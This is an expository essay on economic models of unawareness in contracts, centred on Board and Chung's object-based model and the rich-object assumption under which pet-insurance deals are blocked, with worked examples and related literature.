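# Does unawareness block mutually beneficial deals only when there are many unforeseen possibilities? The rich-object assumption

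## What unawareness is, and the insurance deal used to study it

In logic and economics, unawareness means not having something in mind at all, whereas uncertainty means having a possibility in mind without knowing whether it is true. A man who wonders whether his dog has rabies is uncertain, but a man who has never heard of pyothorax is unaware of it and so can't wonder whether his dog has it. *Awareness* (Schipper 2014), a survey of formal work on the subject, describes unawareness as a lack of conception and uncertainty as a lack of information.

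The difference matters for contracts because one party often has things in mind that the other has never heard of. Pet insurance policies list diseases such as leptospirosis, histiocytoma and tracheobronchitis, and most buyers have no idea what these are even after reading the list. A buyer may well know that his understanding has gaps. He may then fear that the insurer has filled the policy with diseases that no dog ever catches, and turn down a policy that would have served him well. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung, two economic theorists, model this fear in "Object-Based Unawareness: Theory and Applications" (Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design, 2022). In their model, the fear rules out all insurance under a condition they call the rich-object assumption, which is roughly that an insurer can fill a contract with names that never lead to a payment, however the contract is worded.

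### Unawareness and awareness of unawareness

In ordinary speech, being aware of something often means knowing it. "I was aware of the red light" means that the speaker knew the light was red, and "I was not aware that you were in town" means only that he did not know. Contract theory needs a narrower sense of awareness.

One way to distinguish unawareness from lack of knowledge is to consider a claim together with its denial. Schipper points out that anyone who is aware of a claim is also aware of its denial. For example, anyone who can entertain the thought that the mould *Penicillium rubens* has antibiotic properties can also entertain the thought that it has none. Knowledge is different, because nobody knows both a claim and its denial.

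Introspection gives another. The man who is unsure whether his dog has rabies knows that he does not know, whereas the man who has never heard of pyothorax does not know whether his dog has it and does not know that he does not know. Based on this observation, Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini in 1994 defined a person as aware of a claim if he either knows it or knows that he does not know it. Most economic models assume that people always notice their own ignorance, so by this definition the people in those models are aware of everything.

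A person can still believe that there are things he is unaware of, even though he cannot name them. This belief is called awareness of unawareness. Board and Chung (2007), in *Object-Based Unawareness*, the first version of their model, describe a legislator who has overlooked a loophole, x. He cannot know that people can use loophole x to get round his law, and he cannot know that he does not know it. He can still know that there are some loopholes people can use, because that claim does not mention x. The model is built on the idea that people know facts but are unaware of things, so a person is unaware of a fact only because he is unaware of some thing that the fact mentions.

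A little experimental evidence suggests that people do think this way. Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy (2010) had subjects play a game that paid $10 for a win. A hidden strategy always won, and an obvious one won half the time. Some subjects turned down a sure $6 to play, then used the obvious strategy, which is worth $5 on average. Board and Chung adopt the experimenters' explanation that these subjects believed a better strategy existed and hoped to find it once the game began, but did not. This explanation fits, but subjects who simply enjoyed playing would have made the same choices.

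### Where the model comes from

Applied economists were modelling people of this kind before anyone had worked out whether such people were coherent. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009) considers a buyer and a seller who can contract on a known design for a good. With some probability, a different design that neither can yet describe would suit the buyer better. Each side can put effort into thinking before they sign, but may not find the alternative. If they miss it, they must renegotiate later, at a cost. Tirole writes, "Parties are unaware, but aware that they are unaware." His everyday example is a rise in the oil price, which anybody could foresee but the parties may still fail to think of when they fix a price.

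In *Loopholes*, Chung and Fortnow attribute the same attitude to the American founders who opposed a Bill of Rights. Their legislator is unsure whether there are rights he is unaware of. A judge will read his list two centuries later, and a long list may lead the judge to treat any right missing from it as unprotected. For some parameter values, the legislator does best to list no rights, not even those he is aware of. Adding a clause that tells the judge to draw no conclusion from omissions does not change the outcome.

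In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proposed three requirements for any sensible notion of unawareness. A person who is unaware of something does not know it and does not know that he does not know it. He is also unaware of being unaware of it. And he can never know that he is unaware of that specific thing. They then proved that a standard model, in which an event is just a set of states of the world, can meet all three only in trivial cases. Depending on which standard feature of knowledge the model keeps, either the person is aware of everything, or he knows nothing if he is unaware of anything.

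Several repairs followed, but most used formal languages without words like "something" and "everything". In such a language one cannot state that a person thinks he may be missing something, so it was impossible to tell whether Tirole's contracting parties met the three requirements. Board and Chung built their model to close this gap. Their companion paper, *Object-based unawareness* (2021), gives axioms from which one can derive exactly the sentences that hold in every model of their kind, and shows that the people in these models violate none of the introspection requirements. The approach is also closer than it looks to its main rival, developed by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper, in which a person with a poorer vocabulary works with a coarser set of states. *Two models of unawareness* (Board, Chung and Schipper, 2010) shows that one can translate every model of that type into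 an object-based one and, under certain restrictions, translate back.

### States, items and events

The model starts from a set W of states, each a complete description of how things might turn out, and a set O of items (the papers call them "objects"). An item is anything a contract can name, such as a disease, a basement or a roof. O contains every conceivable item, including those that are only names. At each state w, some items are real and others are not. Each person at state w has a set I(w) of states that he considers possible and a set A(w) of items that he is aware of.

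Unlike a standard model, this one defines an event as a pair (R, S), where R is the set of states in which the event holds and S is the set of items its description mentions. Board and Chung compare the sentence that a dog barked with a longer one, which adds that a cat either meowed or kept quiet. The addition is true in every state, so both sentences hold in the same states, and a standard model represents them as the same event. In this model they are different events, because S contains only the dog for the short sentence and both animals for the long one. Someone who has never heard of cats can understand the short sentence but not the long one.

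Given an event (R, S), a person at state w

- is aware of the event if he is aware of every item it mentions, that is, if S ⊆ A(w);
- implicitly knows it if it holds in every state he considers possible, that is, if I(w) ⊆ R;
- knows it, in the full sense, if both conditions hold.

Implicit knowledge is a calculating device, the knowledge he would have if unawareness did not get in the way. Negating an event replaces R by its complement and leaves S alone, and this is why a person in the model is aware of a claim exactly when he is aware of its denial. The ban on knowing one's own specific blind spots follows almost as quickly. "I am unaware of pyothorax" mentions pyothorax, so to know it a man would have to be aware of pyothorax, and then the sentence would be false. (The argument assumes that he never rules out the true state. If he could hold false beliefs, he might wrongly believe himself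 unaware of a thing he has in mind.)

For a particular item x, the event "he is unaware of x" holds at the states where x lies outside A(w), and it mentions x. The general claim "there is something I am unaware of" holds at every state where at least one real item lies outside A(w). It mentions no item, because "something" doesn't name one. If he is aware only of his own income, and at least one other item is real at every state, then the claim is the pair (W, ∅), which is true everywhere and mentions nothing. He is aware of the claim, since the empty set is a subset of whatever he has in mind, and he implicitly knows it, since it holds at every state, including all those he considers possible, so he knows it.

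The same reasoning applies to other claims that don't name particular things, and the insurance problem depends on this. Board and colleagues work through a case with two items, a and b, and a person who is aware only of a. Here "nothing has property Q" amounts to saying that b lacks Q, but because the sentence does not mention b, she can consider it and be unsure whether it is true, while having no idea what might have Q. They add that the modeller could equally have made her certain that nothing has Q, or certain that something does, and that without a context none of these choices is more appropriate than the others. The modeller therefore has to assume what a person believes about the things she cannot name, because unawareness alone does not determine it.

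The real items can differ between possible worlds, so a person can be unsure whether he is missing any. Board and Chung illustrate this with two possible worlds and two candidate rights, freedom of speech and freedom to choose one's own fate. Both are real rights in one world, but only freedom of speech is real in the other. A legislator who has only freedom of speech in mind, and who cannot tell which world he is in, does not know whether there is a right he is unaware of. If the same rights were real in both worlds, he would be certain one way or the other.

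### The insurance game

The insurance game has two players, an insurer and a buyer. The insurer is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average profit. The buyer is risk-averse, meaning that he prefers a certain income to a gamble with the same average. His income is $1, but in some states he suffers a loss that reduces it to $0. The insurer is aware of every item, while the buyer is aware only of his own income.

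Both players consider every state possible and assign the same probabilities to the states, so neither has private information about how likely the loss is. Schipper (2022), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, distinguishes asymmetric awareness from the asymmetric information that economists usually study. Board and Chung's set-up contains only asymmetric awareness. If insurance fails here, it cannot be for the familiar reason that high-risk customers crowd out low-risk ones.

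The game has three stages. First, the insurer proposes a contract (g, h, φ), where g is the premium, h is the payment and φ is a sentence describing when she must pay. The buyer, who cannot bargain, then either accepts the contract and pays the premium or rejects it. If he accepts, chance picks a state, and the insurer must pay h unless she proves in court that what φ describes did not happen.

The triggering sentence uses a fixed vocabulary of names of items, predicates such as "is flooded", and the connectives "not", "and" and "or". "The basement is flooded and the roof is leaking" is a permissible trigger. The sentence may not mention the buyer's income. If it could, there would be no problem, because the contract could promise $1 whenever his income falls to zero, in words he fully understands. The ban makes sense where a court cannot verify income, or where a buyer insured against any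 drop in income would stop working to keep it up. So the parties have to find some other event that coincides with the loss, such as the dog's catching a certain disease, and they can describe it only with names that mean nothing to the buyer. The buyer has full insurance if the contract pays the whole loss in exactly the states where the loss occurs.

The insurer can prove something about an item only if the item is real, so she can prove nothing in court about an invented disease. This restriction matters later, in the discussion of the burden of proof.

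If the diseases had merely slipped the buyer's mind, reading their names in the contract would remind him, and he would be aware of them from then on. Board and Chung treat that case separately. The fear of tricks comes from the case they call genuinely clueless, where he reads "leptospirosis" and learns nothing from it. He takes in only the premium, the payment and the contract form, which is the wording with the names left blank. A policy covering only balanoposthitis and a policy at the same price covering only tracheobronchitis look identical to him. A policy covering both looks different from either, but identical to one covering leptospirosis and brucellosis.

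To keep the analysis manageable, Board and Chung assume throughout that the real items are the same in every state, which they concede is unrealistic. They write Ô for this fixed set. "There are exactly two real items that I am unaware of" mentions no particular item, so if it is true in every state, the buyer knows it. He therefore knows exactly how many real items there are, and he cannot share the doubt of the legislator with two candidate rights.

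He knows much more than the number. Since he assigns the right probabilities to all the states, he also knows such things as "some disease strikes in two states out of three" and "no disease is so rare that it never strikes", when these are true. It is odd for someone who has never heard of a single disease to know these statistics, but the assumption helps isolate the effect of his unawareness. He makes no mistakes in reasoning and has no wrong statistics, so if he turns down a good policy, the cause must be the disease names he doesn't understand and what he expects the insurer to do with them.

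### Tricks, equilibrium and blocked deals

Suppose the buyer has $100 and an even chance of losing $64, and his utility is the square root of his wealth. (Board and Chung scale the loss to $1; larger numbers make the arithmetic easier.) Without insurance he ends with $100 or $36, so his expected utility is half of 10 plus half of 6, which is 8. A certain $64 would give him the same utility, so he would pay up to $36 for full insurance. Full insurance costs the insurer $32 on average, so any premium between $32 and $36 leaves both of them better off. The table uses a premium of $34 and also includes a contract of the same form whose named disease never strikes.

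| Outcome | Buyer's expected utility | Insurer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 8.00 | $0 |
| $34 premium, pays $64 exactly when the loss occurs | 8.12 | $2 |
| $34 premium, never pays | 4.77 | $34 |

The insurer tricks the buyer if the buyer accepts the contract in the last row thinking it is the one in the row above. He then loses much more than he would gain from honest insurance, so on these figures he should sign only if he is at least 96 per cent sure that the contract is the good one.

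He can get such confidence only by working out what an insurer who understands his position would choose to write, not from the names. This requires a notion of equilibrium. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies wherever possible. For example, suppose a seller asks $6 for a sealed envelope that holds either blank paper or a ticket worth $10 to the buyer and $4 to the seller.

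If the buyer were willing to pay, the seller would put blank paper in the envelope and earn $6 instead of $2. The buyer would then have to believe that the paper is blank and would refuse, so no equilibrium contains a sale.

The words "wherever possible" make an exception for offers that nobody makes. If the insurer's strategy never includes a certain contract form, the buyer can't use her strategy to interpret it, and the definition permits him any belief. He may then expect the worst and refuse, which gives her a reason not to offer it. The same game can therefore have one equilibrium without a deal and another in which the two sign.

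A deal is blocked if it would benefit both sides under full awareness but they make it in no equilibrium. A single equilibrium in which the buyer refuses is therefore not enough to show that unawareness blocked the deal. The ticket in the envelope is a simple example of a blocked deal, with the sealed paper standing in for the unknown names. If the envelope were open, the two would trade at $6 and both gain.

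A buyer who thinks he has everything in mind can be tricked into buying a contract that never pays. If he is instead aware of his unawareness and reasons as the equilibrium requires, he expects worthless contracts exactly as often as the insurer writes them, so on average she cannot trick him. But he may refuse the good contract along with the bad. In the table, he then loses 0.12 in utility and the insurer loses her $2, though she might have been willing to write an honest policy if he could have recognised one.

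## The view that unawareness alone is enough to block a deal

Board and Chung illustrate the simplest argument for refusing a contract one doesn't understand with a pet owner who can pay $10 for a promise of $100 if "Barney catches disease xxx". The owner has never heard of xxx. His first reaction is that Barney will surely never catch it, so the insurer will keep the $10 and pay nothing. If this reasoning is right, no buyer in his position will accept any contract with a positive premium, however much both sides could gain from insurance. Board and Chung call this the knee-jerk intuition and think it is half right.

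The reaction has some justification even as it stands. The policy costs $10 and promises $100 if Barney catches the disease, so it breaks even only if he has a one in ten chance of catching it. But a dog catches very few of the diseases that vets have names for. Suppose there are 500 of them and a typical dog catches two in a year. The dog then has a 0.4 per cent chance of catching a disease picked at random, and the promise is worth about 40 cents. An owner who knows only that xxx is the name of some disease has good reason to think $10 is too much.

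But this shows only that the price is too high. If the insurer offered the same policy for 41 cents, a risk-averse owner who would have to pay for the treatment himself might well gain by accepting. So reasoning from a random name explains why the policy would be cheap, but not why no policy would be sold, which is what a blocked deal requires. For suspicion to make the owner refuse, he needs a reason to expect something worse than a random name.

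### Why the buyer should expect the cheaper disease

The insurer's interests give him that reason. Take again the two equally priced policies that look identical to him, one covering only balanoposthitis and the other only tracheobronchitis. Suppose he knows that some diseases are more common and more expensive to treat than others. Board and Chung argue that he can then infer that the policy he is offered covers the cheaper disease. The insurer knows which disease will cost her less, and she knows that he doesn't, so she will name that one.

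For example, suppose either disease costs the owner $100 to treat and the policy pays $100. Each year, one disease strikes 30 dogs in 100 and the other strikes 2. The insurer expects to pay out $30 if the policy names the common disease and $2 if it names the rare one, so she earns $28 more by naming the rare one at any premium the buyer would accept. If he accepted a premium of $31 in the belief that the policy covered the common disease, she would name the rare one and expect to make $29 instead of $1, and his belief would be false. He would also be wrong to think that the policy was merely likely to cover the common disease, because she never has a reason to name it. In equilibrium he must assume that the policy covers the rare disease, and he will pay only a little over $2.

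Board and Chung treat this as a game of imperfect information and conclude that in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium the buyer must be pessimistic about every contract form the insurer actually offers.

They also stress that this pessimism comes from thinking about what the other party will do, not from unawareness itself. The buyer's expectations should change with who picks the disease, even if he remains equally ignorant. If a coin toss decides which name goes into the policy, he should expect an average payout of $16. If a vet who wants the dog protected picks the name, and earns the same fee either way, he should expect $30. He understands neither name in any of these cases, yet only the insurer's choice gives him grounds to expect $2. Nor does the pessimism require unawareness, since a buyer who knew both diseases well would be just as pessimistic if the insurer picked one and covered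 its name with tape.

Like the argument about random names, the strategic argument gets stronger as the number of diseases grows, but for a different reason. A longer list gives the insurer a worse policy to choose, even if the typical policy is no worse. Suppose ten diseases strike 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 per cent of dogs. A randomly chosen policy pays $16.50 on average, while the insurer's choice pays $3. With a hundred diseases, whose chances rise in equal steps from 0.3 to 30 per cent, the random policy still pays about $15, but the insurer's choice pays only 30 cents. If writing and selling a policy costs her a dollar, the 30-cent policy will probably never be sold.

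### When the buyer could read the terms but doesn't

Buyers also sign forms that they could understand with some effort. Someone who buys a phone plan could find out what every clause means, but it might take an afternoon. Avery Katz, in *Your Terms or Mine?* (1990), studies how the law should treat such forms. The traditional common-law rule binds signers to the fine print whether or not they have read it. Katz finds that this rule does little to encourage people to read, contrary to what lawyers have commonly supposed.

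One possible reason the threat of bad terms doesn't make people read contracts is that the drafter can take away the reward for reading. Suppose a seller drafts a take-it-or-leave-it contract and can worsen its terms in small steps, and reading it costs the buyer $1. Once he has read it, he has already spent the dollar, so he will sign as long as the contract is worth its price. A seller who expects him to read therefore has no reason to offer terms worth more than the price. Reading would leave him a dollar worse off than walking away, so he doesn't read. But then the seller does best to write the harshest terms she can, so he will pay only what the contract is worth on those terms.

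Suppose the contract is worth $50 to the buyer on the best terms, which cost the seller $30 to provide, and $20 on the harshest terms, which cost her $15. The best contract would produce a total gain of $20. They instead trade on the harshest terms at a price of $20, for a total gain of $5. They still trade because the contract is worth something to the buyer even on the harshest terms. If it were worth nothing to him on those terms, he would not buy it at any positive price.

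Eric Rasmusen's 2001 paper on the effort of reading contracts comes closer to describing a blocked deal. Fine print can take little effort to write and a lot to read, especially when the reader has to check that no clause is designed to benefit the writer at the reader's expense. The reader may therefore reject a complicated clause outright even though it would help both sides, and the writer, expecting this, may never propose it.

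In these cases, as with the two diseases, the obstacle is possible deception. Even one clause can block a deal if it is bad enough and hard to find, so there need not be many possibilities. A long form matters mainly because it takes longer to read.

Costly reading is also a milder problem than unawareness in one respect, because some buyers can check what they are signing. An owner who can study the word "histiocytoma" and learn nothing can't. Take the same contract, but suppose that only the best and the harshest versions exist and that the price is $40. There is now an equilibrium in which the buyer reads three times in five and 19 contracts out of 20 are good. The seller makes $10 on a good contract. A bad one would earn her $25, but only from the two buyers in five who sign without reading, so on average it also earns her $10. The buyer averages $8.50 whether he reads or not. Occasional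 reading keeps most contracts good here because the seller can't make the good version worse until it is worth only its price.

Requiring the drafter to explain the terms would not obviously help the buyer either. *Duty to Read vs Duty to Disclose Fine Print* (D'Agostino, De Benedetto and Sobbrio, 2023) compares a monopoly with a perfectly competitive market. When consumers bear the duty to read, sellers in both markets disclose their terms only if disclosure costs less than reading. Comparing those costs makes sense for a phone plan, where a plain summary would tell the buyer what he needs to know. If he can't understand the names in the summary, disclosure doesn't help him, however little it costs.

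### When neither side fears a trick

A deal can also fail even when both parties understand the risk equally well. *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2006) considers events whose probabilities and consequences everybody knows but which nobody can adequately describe in advance. The 2003 working paper of the same title gives the example of US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who said that he might never succeed in defining hard-core pornography, "But I know it when I see it." Similarly, university departments decide case by case which candidates deserve tenure, and the three economists know of no research department with a complete written rule.

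In their formal model, two risk-averse people want to share a risk. If an event Z happens, the first is rich and the second poor, and otherwise the reverse is true. Suppose the rich one has $100 and the poor one $36, as in the earlier insurance example, that utility is again the square root of wealth, and that Z has probability one half. Without a contract, each has an expected utility of 8. If they could agree that whoever is rich will pay the other $32, each would have $68 for certain and a utility of 8.25.

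The difficulty is writing down when Z occurs. Each state of the world has an infinite list of features, each either present or absent, and a contract can mention only finitely many. The working paper shows how to build an event that no such contract can track. The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Z consists of the odd ones. (The numbers are only the modeller's labels, so the contract can't use them.) The features are then assigned so that every combination a contract might mention occurs equally often inside and outside Z. For the first two features and the first eight states, the construction looks like this:

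| First feature | Second feature | State in Z | State outside Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 1 | 8 |
| absent | present | 5 | 4 |
| present | absent | 3 | 6 |
| present | present | 7 | 2 |

A contract that mentions both features still leaves even odds on Z in every row. A third feature would solve the problem if there were only these eight states, because it is absent in states 1, 3, 5 and 7 and present in the other four. But in states 9 to 16 it is present in the odd states and absent in the even ones, so over the first sixteen states each combination of three features again occurs once inside Z and once outside. A fourth feature separates those sixteen states but fails over the next sixteen, and so on without end.

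A transfer that depends on such features adds a gamble without offsetting the original risk. Suppose the first person pays $32 when the first feature is present and receives $32 when it is absent. He ends up with $68, $4, $132 or $68, each with probability one quarter, and his expected utility falls to 7.50, below the 8 he has with no contract. More generally, whenever a contract sets different transfers for two describable sets of states, both people would prefer the average of the two transfers, because they bear the same risk from Z in each set and dislike the added variation. Repeating this step leaves the same payment in every state, which only harms whoever has to make it, so the best they can do is a payment of zero, which is the same as having no contract.

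The obstacle here is the difficulty of describing the event, and it requires an infinite set of possibilities. It also requires unusual probabilities. In the construction, the probability of a set is its long-run share of the numbered states, so each state has probability zero although all of them together have probability one. This is impossible in ordinary probability theory, where the probabilities of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on must add up to the total. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that the construction has to depart from this rule. Under the ordinary rule, a long enough finite contract can track any such event as closely as the parties like, and with utilities like these they can come as close as they like to full insurance. In intermediate cases, some features help to predict Z, and the parties sign a useful though imperfect contract.

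The parties may have a way round even the extreme case. Both can recognise Z when it happens, so they could agree in advance to base the payment on each party's later report of whether it occurred. Al-Najjar and colleagues accept that such a scheme is the parties' only hope of making payment depend on an event like Z. It would not help the pet owner, who won't know after a year whether his dog has had tracheobronchitis unless somebody who understands the word tells him.

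Complexity can make a contract ineffective even when the parties can describe everything. In Segal (1999), a buyer and a seller know that only one of n goods will turn out to be worth trading, and they cannot commit not to renegotiate whatever they sign today. This matters when one of them has to invest before the trade. Suppose the seller can spend $6 now on equipment that will save $10 in production. If the two wait until they know which good they want and then split the gains equally, the buyer gets half the saving. The seller gets back $5 for her $6, so she doesn't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The usual remedy is a long-term contract, because a price fixed in advance would let her keep the whole $10.

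A fixed-price contract has to name a good, though. If n goods are equally likely, it names the right one with probability 1/n, and otherwise the parties set it aside and bargain. On average, the seller expects to keep 5 + 5/n dollars of the saving. That is $7.50 with two goods and $6.25 with four, which is enough for her to invest, but with ten goods it is only $5.50, which is too little.

That is about the crudest contract the parties could sign. Segal's result also covers contracts whose terms depend on messages the parties send. As n grows without limit, the outcome under any of these contracts approaches the outcome with no advance contract on trade. Segal extends the result to a wider class of settings in which describing a trade is costly both before and after the parties know which one they want.

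The result clearly depends on the number of goods, but the buyer and seller lose only the benefit of an early contract. They can still contract on the right good once they know which it is. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Eric Maskin and Tirole list Segal's result among a few in which the best contract is as simple as no contract, and they note that such results come from very structured settings with many constraints.

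### The worst thing the insurer can write

No one is unaware of anything in the cases of the undescribable event and the multitude of goods. Large sets of possibilities can make contracts useless there for other reasons, which would remain even if the pet owner learned the name of every disease. The view has to rely on the strategic argument to explain a deal that fails because of his ignorance.

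Under that argument, he values a policy as if it were the worst one the insurer could have written in the same form. In the example with two diseases, the worst policy still paid out for 2 dogs in 100, so he would have paid about $2 for it. If he knew that every real disease struck at least one dog in five, the worst policy would pay out $20 on average, and he would pay at least that much without understanding the name. He can know this in Board and Chung's model because it doesn't refer to any particular disease. So pessimism lowers what he will pay, but it rules out every positive premium only if the worst policy never pays out.

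An owner who is sure that Barney will never catch xxx is assuming that the insurer always has a policy to offer on a disease that never strikes dogs. The insurer needs a real disease of this kind, because she could prove nothing in court about an invented one. Board and Chung attribute the appeal of the knee-jerk intuition to an unstated belief that there are very many real items to choose from, and their theorem replaces this belief with an exact condition, the rich-object assumption. The owner's unawareness of the diseases does not guarantee that at least one of them never strikes dogs, though this is natural to suppose when there are enough of them.

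## The view that a deal fails only when every contract could be worthless

Board and Chung prove that the buyer gets no insurance in any equilibrium if the rich-object assumption holds, and that he can insure in full against at least one loss if it does not.

### The rich-object assumption

In words, the assumption is that every contract either pays in all states or has a version of the same form, naming distinct real items, that pays in none. In symbols, for every sentence φ(a₁, …, aₙ) in L,

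- either ref d(φ(a₁, …, aₙ)) = W,
- or there are n distinct items b₁, …, bₙ in Ô such that ref d(φ(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ∅.

Here L is the set of all triggering sentences that the contract vocabulary allows, φ is one of them, and a₁ to aₙ are the items it names. Replacing only these items with b₁ to bₙ gives a second sentence with the same contract form. The court's way of reading contracts, d, turns a sentence into an event, and ref gives the event's set of states. So ref d(φ) is the set of states in which the court would find that what φ describes has happened. W is the set of all states, ∅ is the empty set, and Ô is the set of real items.

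Contracts that pay in all states are exempt because they are useless as insurance. A buyer who pays a premium and receives the same sum whatever happens still bears all of his risk.

For contracts of the form "Barney catches ___", the assumption requires a real disease that Barney never catches (an empty item). But the contract language also contains "not", so the insurer could offer a policy of the form "Barney does not catch ___". That policy is worthless only if it names a disease that Barney catches in every state. If dogs catch some diseases but none in every state, the assumption is strictly speaking false, however many empty items there are.

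The view can still be true when a contract can depend only on whether the items it names trigger, the meaning of "trigger" is clear, and there are unlimited real items that never trigger and unlimited real items that always do. If a contract pays nothing in some state, we can replace the named items that trigger in that state with items that always trigger, and the others with items that never do. The pattern that led to no payment in that state now occurs in every state, so the new contract never pays.

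A large number of real items is not enough to make the assumption true. If there were a million real diseases and each struck some dogs, none of them would be an empty item. The number of conceivable items does not matter either, because the empty item must be real.

### If the assumption holds, there is no insurance

The proof is based on what the insurer could gain by changing the names. Suppose that in some equilibrium she sometimes offers a contract with premium g, payment h and triggering sentence φ, and the buyer accepts it with positive probability p.

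If the contract pays in all states, she earns g − h for certain whenever the buyer accepts. She could always avoid a loss by asking a premium nobody would pay, so she offers this contract only if h is at most g. The buyer then ends up g − h poorer in every state, or no poorer if g = h, and he has no insurance.

If the contract leaves some state unpaid, the argument goes as follows:

1. By the rich-object assumption, there is a contract with the same form, premium and payment that never pays.
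2. The buyer can't tell the two contracts apart, so he also accepts the worthless one with probability p.
3. The worthless contract therefore earns the insurer pg on average. She can collect this in full because it names only real items, so she can always prove in court that nothing triggered payment.
4. Let π be the probability that the original contract pays. It earns her p(g − πh) on average.
5. In equilibrium, the original contract is a best reply, so p(g − πh) must be at least pg. This is possible only if πh is zero.

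So the original contract never pays anything either. A buyer who reasons correctly will not pay a positive premium for it, and any contract he accepts gives him no insurance.

The probability p cancels out of the comparison. In the earlier example with a $34 premium, the insurer earned $2 from an honest policy and $34 from a worthless one. If the buyer accepted only one offer in twenty, those averages would fall to 10 cents and $1.70, and the insurer would still prefer to cheat. The argument also does not depend on what the buyer believes about offers that nobody makes, so the deal would still fail if the buyer were more trusting. It does assume that the insurer cares only about her profit from this one sale.

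Insurance counts as a blocked deal only if both sides would also gain from it under full awareness. They would if some sentence in the contract language describes an event that matches the loss closely enough. The rich-object assumption allows this, because it requires only that each useful contract have a worthless version of the same form.

The proof also requires the contract to contain names that can be swapped. The contract language has no words such as "any" and "every", and Board and Chung conjecture that adding them would not affect their main results. The proof would probably survive, but the assumption would be harder to satisfy. For example, "Barney catches any disease" names no disease, so the insurer has nothing to replace, and the owner understands every word. If Barney is sometimes ill and sometimes well, this policy pays in some states but not in others and has no worthless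 version.

### If the assumption fails, some loss is insurable

Suppose one contract form breaks the assumption. At least one way of filling it with real items gives a contract that pays nothing in some state, but no way of filling it with distinct real items makes it worthless.

Among all the ways to fill this form with distinct real items, at least one pays with the smallest probability, because there are finitely many states and so only finitely many sets of states in which a contract could pay. Let R be the set of states in which one such version pays. R contains at least one state, since no version is worthless.

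Suppose the buyer loses his income of $1 in exactly the states in R. The cheapest version, with a payment of $1, then insures him in full, leaving him with 1 − g in every state. If the insurer sets g at the highest premium he would accept, she makes a profit, because he is risk-averse and that premium therefore exceeds her expected payout.

The insurer wants to give the buyer as little as she can, but the least she can give him with a contract of this form is the policy he needs. She has no reason to change the names, because every other version costs her at least as much. The buyer can work this out, so he is right to trust the contract.

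Board and Chung leave the rest of the equilibrium to "a simple argument", which one can fill in as follows. Suppose that when the buyer sees any other offer, he assumes the insurer has filled in its form in the way that costs her least, and accepts only if that contract would leave him no worse off than having no insurance. If she has filled it in that way, she can't earn more than she does from full insurance, because the buyer pays most, relative to what he costs her, when she removes all his risk. If she has used costlier names, she earns even less. So no other offer earns her more than the full-insurance contract.

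(The assumption as printed also covers sentences that name unreal items, including forms with more blanks than there are real items. Such forms can break the assumption too, but the proof does not deal with them, since nobody could fill them with distinct real items.)

The result guarantees full insurance against *some* loss, but not necessarily the one the buyer faces. In a world of ordinary diseases, the form "Barney does not catch ___" violates the assumption. The cheapest version names the most common disease, so the buyer can insure in full against a loss that occurs exactly when Barney does not catch that disease. An owner who fears a vet's bill has little use for this insurance, and unawareness may still block his deal even though the assumption is false.

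### An example with three states

Board and Chung test the knee-jerk intuition on a small example with three equally likely states. Apart from the buyer's income, the only real items are a and b. Item a triggers payment in states 1 and 2, and item b triggers payment in state 1. The other names on the list, c, d and so on, refer to nothing. The buyer knows that there are two real items he is unaware of and that neither is empty.

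In the published version, the buyer suffers his loss in states 1 and 2. But the condition under which he accepts a policy with a payment of $1, numbered (9) in the paper, is

3U(1 − g) ≥ 2U(1) + U(0),

where U is his utility from income. The right-hand side adds up his utility without insurance, and it contains two states with full income and one with none. The left-hand side gives him the same income in all three states. Both sides fit a loss that occurs only in state 1, together with a policy naming b. If he suffered the loss in states 1 and 2, the right-hand side would be U(1) + 2U(0). The policy naming b would also pay him nothing in state 2, where he would owe the premium without having any income.

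It isn't certain which half of the example Board and Chung intended. They also write that the buyer suffers a loss "at least" whenever the less frequent item triggers, which fits the published loss event better than it fits the inequality. Their drafts include one from August 2007, a Pittsburgh working paper issued under the present title in 2008 and revised in March 2009, and a December 2011 draft listed on Board's website. A revision may have changed one half of the example but not the other, but this is a guess. Moving the loss to state 1 is the smallest repair, since it keeps the inequality, the payment and the equilibrium contract as they are.

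Suppose the loss occurs only in state 1 and the buyer's utility is the square root of his income. Without insurance, he has nothing in state 1 and $1 in the other two states, so his expected utility is 2/3. With full insurance at premium g, he has 1 − g for certain. He accepts if √(1 − g) is at least 2/3, so the most he will pay is 5/9 of a dollar. The insurer's expected payout is 1/3, which leaves her an expected profit of 2/9. The table compares the names she could put in the blank at this premium.

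| Item named | States in which she pays | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| a | 1 and 2 | 2/3 | −1/9 |
| c, which does not exist | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | −4/9 |

Naming a loses her money because a triggers twice as often as b. Naming c, which looks like the obvious trick, costs her the most because c does not exist, so she can prove nothing about it and must pay in every state. She therefore names b, and the buyer knows she will, though he does not know what b is.

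The buyer does not need to predict the insurer's choice. Item a pays in every state where b pays, and c pays in every state, so b is the worst policy he could be buying. At any premium below 5/9, he gains from buying whatever he believes about the name. The insurer can therefore always make a sale at a premium just under 5/9, and no equilibrium leaves the buyer without insurance. This is stronger than the general result, which guarantees only that some equilibrium contains full insurance.

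Trust can matter when the triggers do not overlap in this way. Suppose trigger a led to payment only in state 2, while trigger b still led to payment only in state 1. Both policies would then cost the insurer 1/3, so she would have no reason to prefer either. In one equilibrium, she names b and the buyer accepts. In another, he suspects that any such policy names a and refuses it, so she never offers it. The deal is therefore possible but not guaranteed.

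Board and Chung's conclusion that some insurance is possible still holds under the published loss event. Suppose the buyer has $100 in state 3 and only $36 in states 1 and 2. A policy naming b, with a premium of $7.30 and a payment of $21, raises his expected utility from 7.333 to 7.345 and earns the insurer 30 cents on average. This policy covers only part of his risk because it pays nothing in state 2. A policy that paid when at least one of two named items triggered would cover both bad states, because a and b are the only real items she could name.

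In the corrected example, adding a third real item that never triggered payment would be enough to spoil the policy, because the insurer could name that item and keep the whole 5/9. The buyer would then refuse any policy of the form "___ triggers" at a positive premium, though a policy that named more items might still benefit him.

### What if the buyer can look the names up?

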